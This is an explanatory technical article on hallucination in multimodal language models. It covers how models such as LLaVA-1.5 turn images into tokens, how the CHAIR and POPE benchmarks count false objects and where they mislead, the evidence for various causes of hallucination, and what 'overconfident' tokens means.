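# Hallucination in multimodal large language models: causes, token-level mitigation and penalties on overconfident tokens

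## How a multimodal model writes about an image, and how its hallucinations are counted

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some also accept video or audio. Many papers call them large vision-language models (LVLMs). People use MLLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about them and interpret medical scans, and all of these uses require the answer to match the image. MLLMs sometimes describe objects, colors or positions that are not in the image, which researchers call hallucination.

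### What counts as a hallucination

The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucination as a response that does not align with the visual content. It sorts the errors by what the text gets wrong. For example, a photograph might show one brown dog asleep on a gray couch, with a closed book to its left. Mentioning a cat in the caption would be an object hallucination. Calling the dog white would be an attribute error, "two dogs" would be a count error, and "a book to the right of the dog" would be a relation error.

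Surveys classify counting errors differently. Bai and colleagues place them under attributes, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of objects at the object level, along with their type and location. Two papers that both report "attribute hallucination" may therefore have included different errors.

A caption can also leave things out. Researchers mostly do not count omission as hallucination, partly because human judges mind it less. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites a captioning contest in which correctness mattered more to the judges than specificity. But not counting omissions means that a model can avoid errors by writing very little.

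A multimodal model can contradict the image or make a factual error about the world. Chen and colleagues call the first a failure of faithfulness and the second a failure of factuality. Their example of the second is a model that mistakes the glass pyramid of the Louvre for the pyramids of Egypt. An output can also be factually correct but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for text summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is true of the world but still a hallucination, because it contradicts its source. Similarly, a caption that calls a banana yellow is a hallucination if the photograph has been edited to make the banana blue. Work on text-only models is mostly about factuality. For MLLMs the main concern is faithfulness, as *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a decoding method of that name,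 notes. From here on, "hallucination" means a failure of faithfulness.

### From pixels to logits

Most experiments on token-level remedies include LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is old and small by current standards, with a language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters, but its design is simple enough to follow in full. It consists of a vision encoder, a projector and the language model.

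The encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. It takes the photograph of the dog at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. Its layers turn each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows in the context of the rest of the picture.

The language model cannot use these vectors directly. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it represents each token by a vector of a set length. The projector maps the encoder's output into the same space as these token vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the first LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix W that turned the visual features Z into image tokens H = W·Z. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. In both models,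 each patch yields one image token, a vector that the language model takes as input like a word's vector, although it corresponds to no word. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 image tokens per picture, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, two other common test models, compress the image into 32.

The image tokens and the tokens of the user's prompt ("Please describe this image in detail") now form one sequence. In the 7-billion-parameter version it passes through the 32 layers of Vicuna, the language model, a layer count that *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) gives. Every layer contains an attention step, in which each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. The layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To find how much token i draws from token j, it multiplies i's query with j's key to get a single score and scales the score by the square root of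 D, the length of those vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √D) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √D)

The sum runs only over tokens up to and including i. Token i receives a mix of these tokens' values, in proportion to the weights. Each layer runs several such computations in parallel, each called an attention head. The weights in a head are positive and add up to one, so a head that puts 0.7 of its weight on a full stop in the caption so far has 0.3 left for all other tokens, including the 576 image tokens.

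After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, write the logit of a candidate y at step t as z(y | v, x, y₍<t₎), where v is the image, x the prompt and y₍<t₎ the text so far. A hallucination arises when the probabilities favor a token for something that v does not support.

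The decoding program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end-of-text token. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for every later token, and ordinary decoding has no step that removes it. The probability of a whole caption is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it.

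### Choosing the next token

The logits do not settle which token comes out. That depends on the decoding strategy. Suppose the caption so far reads "A dog sleeps on the", and, to keep the sums short, that only three candidates have any appreciable probability:

| Candidate | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 2.0 | 7.39 | 55% |
| bed | 1.5 | 4.48 | 33% |
| rug | 0.5 | 1.65 | 12% |

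Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "couch" on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a third of the runs would write "bed". Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of top candidates whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, say 80%. Here "couch" and "bed" together reach 88%, so "rug" is excluded and the probability of "bed" rises to 38%.

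Beam search keeps several partial captions and compares them by the probability of the whole sequence. With two beams, it keeps both "couch" and "bed". If the best continuation after "couch" has a probability of 40% and the best after "bed" has 90%, the two sequences score about 0.22 and 0.30. The "bed" sequence is now ahead, although it is false and greedy decoding would have dropped it. Beam search favors text to which the model assigns a high overall probability, whether or not that text fits the picture.

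The choice of decoding strategy directly affects accuracy on yes/no questions. In an example from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), LLaVA-1.5 is asked whether an image contains a cell phone, and it gives "No", the right answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding is always right on this question and sampling is wrong about one time in eleven, although the model extracted the same information from the image in both cases. A method tested against sampling can therefore look good merely by making the output more nearly greedy. Bendre and colleagues found that this effect explains most of the captioning gains of three well-known methods.

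### CHAIR: counting false objects in captions

To compare methods, researchers usually count hallucinations in free-form captions with CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Rohrbach and colleagues introduced it because standard caption scores, which measure similarity to human-written captions, did not reliably penalize invented objects. In one of their examples, a model wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", although there was no bench in the image. This caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a popular similarity score, while a rival caption without the bench scored 0.54.

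CHAIR works on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 categories of object. A script splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map words to categories, so that "player" counts as a person. It then compares the result with the objects known to be in the image. That reference list is the union of COCO's own labels and the objects that human captions of the same image mention. Both sources are necessary: COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people writing captions leave out much of what is there. The two scores are:

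CHAIR-I = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Lower scores are better for both CHAIR-I and CHAIR-S. Suppose a model captions two images. For the dog on the couch, it writes "A dog sleeps on a couch next to a book and a cup", but there is no cup. For a second photograph, it correctly writes "A woman sits on a bench beside her bicycle." The captions mention four and three objects, one of them false, so CHAIR-I is 1/7, or 14%. One of the two captions contains an error, so CHAIR-S is 50%. If the first caption also invented a clock and a vase, CHAIR-I would rise to 3/9, or 33%, but CHAIR-S would stay at 50%. *THRONE* (2024), a later benchmark, criticizes CHAIR-S for registering that a caption contains a hallucination but not how many.

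The OPERA paper swaps the formulas for CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I, but its results follow the usual convention. For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 new tokens, Huang and colleagues report a CHAIR-S of 45.0 and a CHAIR-I of 14.7. Under the formulas as printed, these scores would mean that 45% of all object mentions were false but fewer than 15% of the captions contained a false one, which is close to impossible for captions of similar length.

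CHAIR is easy to compute because it matches words mechanically, but this also limits what it can detect. It covers only 80 object categories, so it does not count an invented fireplace as a hallucination. It also ignores any word missing from its synonym list, whether the word is right or wrong. It does not check colors, positions or numbers. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that CHAIR cannot catch a caption that describes two people where the image has one. The same paper lists cases where CHAIR wrongly flags a word as a hallucination. If a caption for an empty park says it looks like a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR flags "people". The word "orange" was mislabeled so often that the paper excludes it from its analyses.

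CHAIR is also sensitive to the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the first LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. CHAIR-S rose from 32.7 to 62.7, in part because the second set of captions was longer. CHAIR also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model that correctly names only one object in each image gets a perfect score. Careful evaluations now guard against both problems. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) uses the same prompt, length limit and 500 COCO images for every method it compares. It also reports recall, the share of the objects in the images that the captions mention, alongside the two CHAIR scores.

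### POPE: asking about one object at a time

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a benchmark by Li and colleagues, replaces captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" In the standard version, each split asks six questions about each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, for 1,500 questions of each kind. The three splits share their "yes" questions and differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random split chooses them at random. The popular split chooses the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset but missing from the image. The adversarial split chooses the absent objects that most often appear together with what the image does show, such as a keyboard when there is a mouse.

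The adversarial split is usually the hardest. InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly, 81.4% of the popular ones and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes").

Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested answered "yes" to nearly every question, in some cases 99% of the time or more, and they call these models "over confident". This weakens one of their arguments. They argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR, citing the fact that LLaVA's F1 only ranges from 66.7 to 68.7 across four wordings of the question. But LLaVA's scores were stable largely because it almost always answered "yes", and a program that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 on a balanced set, whatever the wording.

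A milder lean toward "yes" or "no" is harder to notice and can pass for progress. Consider a cautious model and 200 questions, half of them about objects that are present. Now add the same constant to the logit of "yes" on every question:

| | "Yes" to 100 present objects | "Yes" to 100 absent objects | Accuracy | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75 | 5 | 85% | 40% |
| After | 88 | 10 | 89% | 49% |

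Accuracy rises by four points and F1 rises from 83 to 89, even though the constant contains no information about any image. It only moves the point at which the model switches from "no" to "yes". Because the model had answered "no" too often, the change corrects more answers than it makes wrong, but it also doubles the number of hallucinated objects, from 5 to 10. The same change would lower accuracy in a model that already says "yes" too often.

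Yin and colleagues observed both outcomes with visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions the model makes from a noisy copy of the image. On the random COCO split, it raised LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% and its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about GQA, another image collection, the share of "yes" answers was already 54.0%. The method raised it to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. POPE accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the share of "yes" answers and the balance of the test. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) builds a similar test from a different photo collection, with three absent objects for each present one, so a program that always answers "no" would be right 75% of the time.

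Some of POPE's labels are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked all 500 images by hand. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% named an object that was not in the image, such as a scooter that COCO's annotators had labeled a motorcycle, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the questions labeled "no", 1.7% had the wrong label and 4.3% were ambiguous. This imbalance favors models that readily answer "yes", because they get credit for matching the wrong labels. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of the 17 models compared on average F1.

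Many models now get more than 90% of both kinds of question right, so faulty labels make up a large part of the remaining errors. *SpecLook* (November 2026), which describes a system that chooses where in an image to look, reports 234 answers after a single look that were wrong by the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 41 were removed as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors. For a model this strong, bad labels alone could produce a gain of about a point on the original POPE.

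CHAIR and POPE test only for the presence of objects. AMBER (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also tests attributes (including number and action) and relations. It uses open descriptions and yes/no questions on 1,004 hand-annotated images. On the yes/no questions, LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of 83.3 for existence, 64.6 for attributes and 65.6 for relations, so a method that reduces false objects may not reduce the more common kinds of error.

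## Why models describe things that are not in the image

Researchers have proposed several causes of hallucination: the language model's predictions from text alone, the image's weakening influence as the caption grows, earlier mistakes that later words build on, and the image tokens themselves. Most of the evidence is correlational, meaning that researchers found a quantity that rises or falls with hallucination. Fewer experiments provide the stronger test of changing the suspected cause and counting hallucinations again.

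### Language priors and co-occurrence

The language model inside an MLLM learned to predict text before developers connected it to an image encoder. After "The road is busy with", it gives "cars" a high probability whatever the photograph shows. Researchers call this expectation the language prior. Training on captioned images adds to it, because some objects nearly always appear together. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on many descriptions that include both grass and sky, which tends to mention both even when the image shows only grass.

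They measured this tendency with a co-occurrence score. If S(a) is the set of descriptions that mention object a, the score for two objects is:

co-occurrence(a, b) = |S(a) ∩ S(b)| / (|S(a)| + |S(b)|)

Suppose 1,000 descriptions mention grass, 800 mention sky and 600 mention both. The pair's score is 600/(1,000 + 800), or 0.33. Two objects that always appear together would score 0.5. A caption's score is the sum of the scores for all pairs of a hallucinated object and another object in the caption. Captions with hallucinations scored higher than captions without, but this is weak evidence. Under the formula as printed, a caption with no hallucinated object automatically scores zero, and a caption that names many objects has more pairs to add up.

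Editing the image gives a better test. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, searched a large collection of annotated photographs for pairs of objects that often occur together, and had an image-editing model erase one of the two. One edited photograph shows a skateboard without wheels, and a question asks whether there are four wheels beneath it. In a second task they changed a familiar attribute, for instance by giving a squirrel spiky quills instead of soft gray fur. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, when the models answered directly:

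| Model | Erased object | Changed attribute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 29.3 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 64.5 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.0 | 56.3 |

All three Qwen models beat the older LLaVA, but the newest, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse on erased objects than its two predecessors. It also had the highest score of the four models on two perception tasks, with 79.9% on spotting changes between two images and 69.3% on counting. Better perception therefore did not bring a matching gain on erased objects.

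The accuracies reflect more than the prior. Some questions are traps, such as whether there are "wheels or chicken wings" under the skateboard, where the right answer is neither. The models averaged 31.6% on trap questions about erased objects and 57.8% on direct ones. Every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, and the main results include no matching score on the unedited photographs. Accuracy was highest, at 69.3%, on questions that first state the normal case ("Skateboards typically have four wheels"), even though these should strengthen the prior. Zhou, Jia and colleagues suggest that such a reminder makes the model more vigilant, but it may instead be a hint that something in the picture is unusual.

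A language model sorted the errors that the tested models made when reasoning step by step. In about half of the wrong answers about changed attributes, the model stated the usual attribute and barely examined the image. In another 13%, its reasoning first described the odd attribute correctly and then went back to the usual one.

The image itself can lead a model to name an object that is not there. Image tokens that represent a dining table can make "cup" likely, just as the word "table" can. *HII-DPO* (2026) uses the term "scene-conditioned hallucination" for cases where a model still names an erased object because the rest of the scene, in the picture or in the prompt, suggests it. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that a model often named people, cups and bottles in photographs of dining tables that contained none of them. Removing a few directions that the paper links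 to text statistics from the model's embedding space lowered the rate substantially for every category. This experiment complements those with edited photographs because it changed the suspected bias inside the model instead of the image.

Another way to look for the prior is to compare a model's predictions with and without the image, as *NoLan* (2026) does for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE questions. The two sets of predictions were more alike on the questions where the model hallucinated, although its vision encoder, tested alone, could usually tell whether the object was there. This is consistent with the answer coming from the prior, but the evidence is only correlational.

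### The fading influence of the image

Hallucinations are more common late in a caption. Zhou, Cui and colleagues found this in 2023, and later work has confirmed it many times. One explanation is that the image matters less and less as the text grows. Favero, Zancato and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, measured this directly. At each step they computed the next-token probabilities twice, once with the image and once without it, keeping the prompt and the caption so far the same. The distance between the two results is their prompt dependency measure. They mainly use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap:

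H(p, q) = √( ½ · Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

For the caption "A dog sleeps on the" in the previous section, the model gave "couch" 55%, "bed" 33% and "rug" 12%. If it would give them 20%, 60% and 20% without the image, the distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.26, so the image has a clear effect on this token. A distance of 0 would mean that the image had no effect.

In captions that LLaVA wrote for COCO photographs, the average distance between the model's next-token predictions with and without the image fell steadily over the first hundred or so tokens. The number of hallucinated objects was very low at the start and rose over the same stretch. Favero and colleagues call this fall in distance "conditioning dilution" or a "fading memory effect".

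A small distance between the model's predictions with and without the image does not show that a token is wrong, as the paper acknowledges. Articles and prepositions are easy to predict without the image, and so is "butter" after "peanut". In one of the paper's captions, "kitchen" was likely even without the image because the text had already mentioned a chef. The pass without the image still receives the caption so far, which contains information the model took from the image earlier. Part of the fall in distance as the caption gets longer would therefore occur even in a caption with no errors. The measure cannot distinguish between a distance that is low because the model neglects the image and one that is low because the earlier text makes the next words easy to guess.

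*Seeing Far and Clearly* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why attention to the image fades as the caption grows. Many language models encode word order with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them and tends to shrink as that distance increases. Since the image tokens come before the caption, each new word is further from them than the previous one.

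Attention to the image would probably fall even without this encoding, because attention weights must add up to one. Suppose every token received the same score. With 576 image tokens and 60 prompt tokens, the image would get 91% of the weight at the start of the caption and 69% after 200 caption tokens. Real scores are far from equal, but each new text token still takes a share of the same total.

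Length itself may not cause hallucination. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested this on 500 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. They either cropped each photograph to a central square of about a third of its area, or put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response, and adding more sentences to the prompt made them appear earlier still. They argue that a model asked for a full description names the objects it can recognize and then adds plausible ones, and that it starts adding them sooner when there is less left to describe.

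Cropping the image is better evidence that something other than text length is involved, because it adds no text. Adding sentences to the prompt puts more text between the image and the answer, so the image's fading influence could also explain that result.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* tests another explanation for why hallucinations usually appear late in a caption. Models usually describe large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognize, for later. When the researchers told LLaVA-1.5-13B to start with the smallest or least obvious things, hallucinations moved much closer to the beginning of the caption. So the usual pattern comes partly from the order in which models describe objects.

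### Snowballing

A model chooses each new word based partly on what it has already written, so one false object can make others more likely. Tang and colleagues describe a caption that mentions a nonexistent bridge and then describes its handrails. They call the bridge an initial hallucination and the handrails a snowball hallucination, because handrails are a reasonable thing to mention after a bridge. They sorted the hallucinations of three models into these two types and found that snowball hallucinations made up a large share, especially in video descriptions.

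Zhou, Cui and colleagues had already proposed that hallucinations may cluster near the end of captions because errors of this kind build up. But one error following another does not show that the first caused the second. A river in the photograph could have led the model to mention both the bridge and the handrails. A direct test would be to delete the bridge from the unfinished caption, leave everything else in place and check whether the probability of "handrails" drops.

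A result from Zheng and colleagues suggests that snowballing is not the main source of false objects, at least in captions of single images. They asked for a description of each image with five different prompts and recorded which hallucinated objects recurred. On average, only about 30% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. If most false objects resulted from chance errors earlier in the text, they should vary more between responses. The repetition suggests that something in the image, or in the model's fixed associations with it, triggers the same mistakes. Snowballing may still add more false objects after the first.

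### Faults on the visual side

The language model can only use the visual information the encoder provides. An experiment in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) added noise to the images in POPE, and LLaVA-1.5's scores fell as the noise increased. Poor visual information therefore leads to more errors, but the experiment does not show whether the same problem occurs with ordinary, clear photographs.

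In *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined whether hallucination is related to epistemic uncertainty in the vision encoder, meaning uncertainty that comes from the model's parameters rather than from noise in the data. They measured it with Monte Carlo dropout, running the encoder many times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off and recording how much the vector for each image patch (its visual token) changed. More variation indicates more uncertainty. When they grouped the most uncertain tokens by variance, groups with higher variance were associated with higher CHAIR scores, which indicate more object hallucination, and the rank correlation was statistically significant.

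A cluttered photograph might produce both uncertain tokens and more hallucinations, which would explain this correlation, so Seo and colleagues also intervened on the uncertain tokens. Because a thousand runs per image is slow, they approximated the uncertainty with an adversarial attack, which searches over 100 steps for a tiny change to the pixels that moves the encoder's output as far as possible. Patches whose vectors shift most in the early layers count as uncertain. The resulting map closely matched the one from dropout and took about a fifth of the time. They then blocked the uncertain tokens from the attention step in the encoder's middle layers. Uncertainty and both CHAIR scores fell, again by a statistically significant amount. Because they changed only the vision encoder, the improvement must have come through the image tokens and not through a new rule for choosing words.

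Che, Liu and colleagues, in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, traced individual false objects to individual image tokens. They first had to find the layers where attention falls on the right part of the image. For real objects in 500 COCO images, they measured the share of a word's attention to the image that fell inside the object's bounding box. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this share was above 55% from about layer 10 to layer 25 and peaked at layer 15. In the last layer, most attention to the image went to a few attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of weight but carry little information.

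At layer 15, words for hallucinated objects also attended to specific regions, usually ones that show something related. A nonexistent baseball glove, for example, could draw on the part of the image with the ball. LLaVA-1.5's caption for a photograph of a fruit stand included apples and oranges that were not there. Che and colleagues replaced the 14 image tokens that received the most attention from these two words with zeros. The new caption omitted the apples and oranges and correctly included kiwis. Zeroing just three of the tokens, all from an area that shows papayas, was enough. When the researchers converted these three tokens' internal vectors into words with the model's own output matrix, a technique called the logit lens, the results included "apple" and "orange", so the model had misidentified the papayas before it generated any text.

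The same effect appeared across 200 images that reliably caused hallucinations. Zeroing the five image tokens that the model attended to most for each false object removed 74% of the false objects, and the share of captions with any hallucination fell from 100% to 32%. Zeroing eight tokens removed about 80% of hallucinated objects and about 10% of real ones. The method, called EAZY, zeroes about 1.5% of the image tokens, which for LLaVA-1.5 is eight or nine out of 576.

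The comparison with real objects is important because deleting parts of an image could make a model drop any object. But real objects may also survive because they cover more of the image. A real dog may cover a hundred patches, so the model can still recognize it when eight are missing, while an apple that the model wrongly reports may depend on only three. The few real objects that did disappear were mostly small or at the edge of the picture, which is consistent with this explanation. The experiment shows that many false objects depend on little visual evidence, but not that the tokens involved are faulty in some special way.

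Zeroing a few image tokens can remove hallucinated objects from a model's description, which should not happen if those objects came purely from the language prior. This weakens the common view that models hallucinate by writing text without regard to the image. Many of these objects seem to need both an image region that resembles or suggests them and a prior that makes them plausible.

### Do hallucinated words get less attention to the image?

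A popular claim says that a model pays less attention to the image when it hallucinates. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multi-modal Large Language Models via Image Token Attention-Guided Decoding*, reported figures for it. They had four models describe 100 random images, split the descriptions into segments with and without hallucinations, and averaged the attention weight that the tokens in each segment gave to the image tokens:

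| Model | Segments without hallucination | Segments with hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.0% | 10.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 40.2% | 37.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 59.8% | 56.0% |

In all four models, hallucinated segments received less attention on average than correct ones, but the gaps are small, between 6% and 9% of the higher figure. The averages also ignore where in the description a segment occurs, which matters because attention falls as the text grows. Xu and colleagues know this, and they point out that in a caption about a boy on a skateboard, two hallucinated segments received less attention than the correct segments that came after them. This is evidence against position as the explanation in that caption, but it is only one example.

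Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, tested the popular claim that models attend less to the image when they hallucinate an object. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 COCO images and, for every word that names an object, averaged the attention to the 20 most attended image patches over layers 5 to 18. Overall, the model attended more to the image for correct objects than for hallucinated ones. But when they compared words at the same position in the caption, it attended at least as much for hallucinated objects at most positions.

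Both results can be true at once. A trend that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The following invented figures show how it happens:

| | Correct objects | Their average attention | Hallucinated objects | Their average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the caption | 80 | 20% | 20 | 22% |
| Late in the caption | 20 | 10% | 80 | 12% |
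| All | 100 | 18% | 100 | 14% |

In both halves of the caption, hallucinated objects get two points more attention than correct ones. Yet their overall average is four points lower, because most of them occur late, when attention to the image is low for every word. The difference in the bottom row reflects only when each kind of word tends to appear, so it doesn't show that low attention accompanies hallucination.

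Repetition also distorts the averages. A model attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it mentions it again. Correct objects come up repeatedly in a caption, while most hallucinated objects appear once, so a larger share of hallucinated mentions are first mentions. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between correct and hallucinated objects largely vanished. Hallucinated objects had received more attention at matched positions mostly because of repetition, and less attention overall because of position. Zohrabi and colleagues conclude that attention averaged over many layers and heads is an unreliable sign of hallucination. They leave open the possibility that individual heads carry useful information, and their own detector uses attention from individual heads.

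*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* reaches a similar result with a different method. It measures how often a detector ranks a hallucinated object as more suspicious than a correct one, where chance is 50%. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, a detector that adds up attention to the image scored 81.4%, while one that only counts the tokens before the object's name scored 83.2%.

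The researchers then deleted the sentences before an object in the caption, and the attention-based detector rated the object as less likely to be hallucinated. Replacing those sentences with neutral filler changed the rating little. They attribute 93% of the drop to the change in the object's position alone. The detector also kept nearly all of its accuracy when they replaced the photograph with a blank gray image, so it could hardly have relied on comparing the object with the picture.

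The attention-based detector does somewhat better against position on newer models. It reached 79.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 73.9% for position, and 76.2% on Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 72.2%. Attention may carry some information beyond position in these models, but position still accounts for much of the detector's performance.

There is a more basic problem with attention weights. A weight says how much of one token's value enters the mix, but not whether this changes the output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, therefore multiply each weight by its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss for the predicted token changes when the weight changes:

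saliency(i, j) = | weight(i, j) × ∂loss / ∂weight(i, j) |

For example, a full stop with an attention weight of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.004. A noun with a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.5 has a saliency of 0.05, more than ten times as much. An attention map would highlight the full stop, although the prediction depends far more on the noun.

In Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention maps looked similar for correct and hallucinated words, but saliency maps differed. In a description of a room, the correct word "wallpaper" depended strongly on the words just before it, while the hallucinated word "blue" depended only weakly on any earlier output. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of contextual memory. The saliency of the user's prompt also differed, but it had no significant effect on accuracy in 500 samples, so they do not regard it as the main cause.

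This drop in saliency is unexpected under the language-prior explanation, because a word that came from the text alone should depend strongly on that text. However, the two confounders from *HaloProbe* could also affect saliency. For example, "wallpaper" occurs twice in the description of the room, and a repeated word may depend on its earlier mention. Comparing first mentions at matched positions would show whether the drop is related to hallucination itself.

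### Which causes researchers have tested by intervention

The evidence is most direct for visual causes. Noise, masking in the encoder and the removal of single image tokens all changed the number of hallucinations. The evidence for co-occurrence comes from edited photographs and the experiment on embedding directions. Experiments with cropped images and reordered descriptions show that hallucinations can appear earlier in a caption without added text, so length cannot be the whole cause.

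The evidence that falling reliance on the image causes hallucination is correlational, as is the evidence for snowballing. Results from M3ID, a decoding method from Favero and colleagues, indirectly support the role of falling reliance. M3ID increasingly boosts the image's contribution as the caption grows, and it reduced the percentage of hallucinated objects by 25% for a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. The claim that models pay less attention to the image when they produce hallucinated words also rests on correlation, and it did not hold up after accounting for position and repetition.

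A method can reduce hallucination without proving the explanation that motivated it. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the model's attention to its own most recent words, which lowered CHAIR-S for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 48.0 to 38.4. OPERA is based on nearly the opposite explanation, that the model relies too heavily on a few earlier tokens, which Huang and colleagues call summary tokens. It penalizes that reliance, and in the same comparison it lowered CHAIR-S to 45.2.

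## What makes a token overconfident

Papers on hallucination use "confidence" for at least three quantities, so methods that penalize "overconfident" tokens differ in what they measure. The most common quantity is token probability, the probability a model assigns to the token it emits. The second is based on attention. OPERA treats a model as over-trusting when most of the attention weight from new tokens goes to a few earlier ones. The third is stated confidence, which a model writes as part of its answer, such as "I am 90% sure there is a cup."

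### Three kinds of confidence

A token can have a low probability when attention is concentrated, or a high probability when attention is spread out. For example, an attention head might put 70% of its weight on the full stop that ended the last sentence. The next word could still be "The", "A", "There" or "In", so no candidate has a high probability. In the opposite case, "couch" might have a probability of 95% while the head spreads its weight evenly over 60 image patches that show the couch.

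Concentrated attention may be a good sign when it falls on the image, even though it may be a bad one when it falls on a full stop. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer models, attention to the image patches was more spread out for hallucinated words than for correct ones.

Token probability and stated confidence can also disagree. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) showed models an image again without the caption they had written for it, and asked about the objects they had named, with questions such as "Is there a cup in this image?" The models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated, even though greedy decoding had picked those words as the most probable. Conversely, a model could choose "cup" at 35% probability and then write "There is definitely a cup", since that statement is just more generated text.

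Stated confidence scores can be unreliable even when a model is trained to produce them. Abebe and Moslem (*SpanCalib-VLM*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to mark hallucinated passages in other models' answers, then compared its scores with the share of human annotators who agreed. The correlation was 0.285, compared with 0.369 for a much smaller classifier trained to predict that share directly. They describe the generative model as overconfident, but a correlation cannot show this because adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged.

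Another approach is to ask the same question several times. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, rephrase a yes/no question n times and compute one of two scores:

self-consistency = number of answers that match the majority / n

self-confidence = sum of the probabilities of those matching answers / n

If four of five answers are "yes", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, self-consistency is 0.8 and self-confidence is 0.6. On the adversarial split of POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 83.5% of the time with self-consistency and 84.9% with self-confidence. The gap shrank to 0.1 points when a newer language model wrote the rephrasings.

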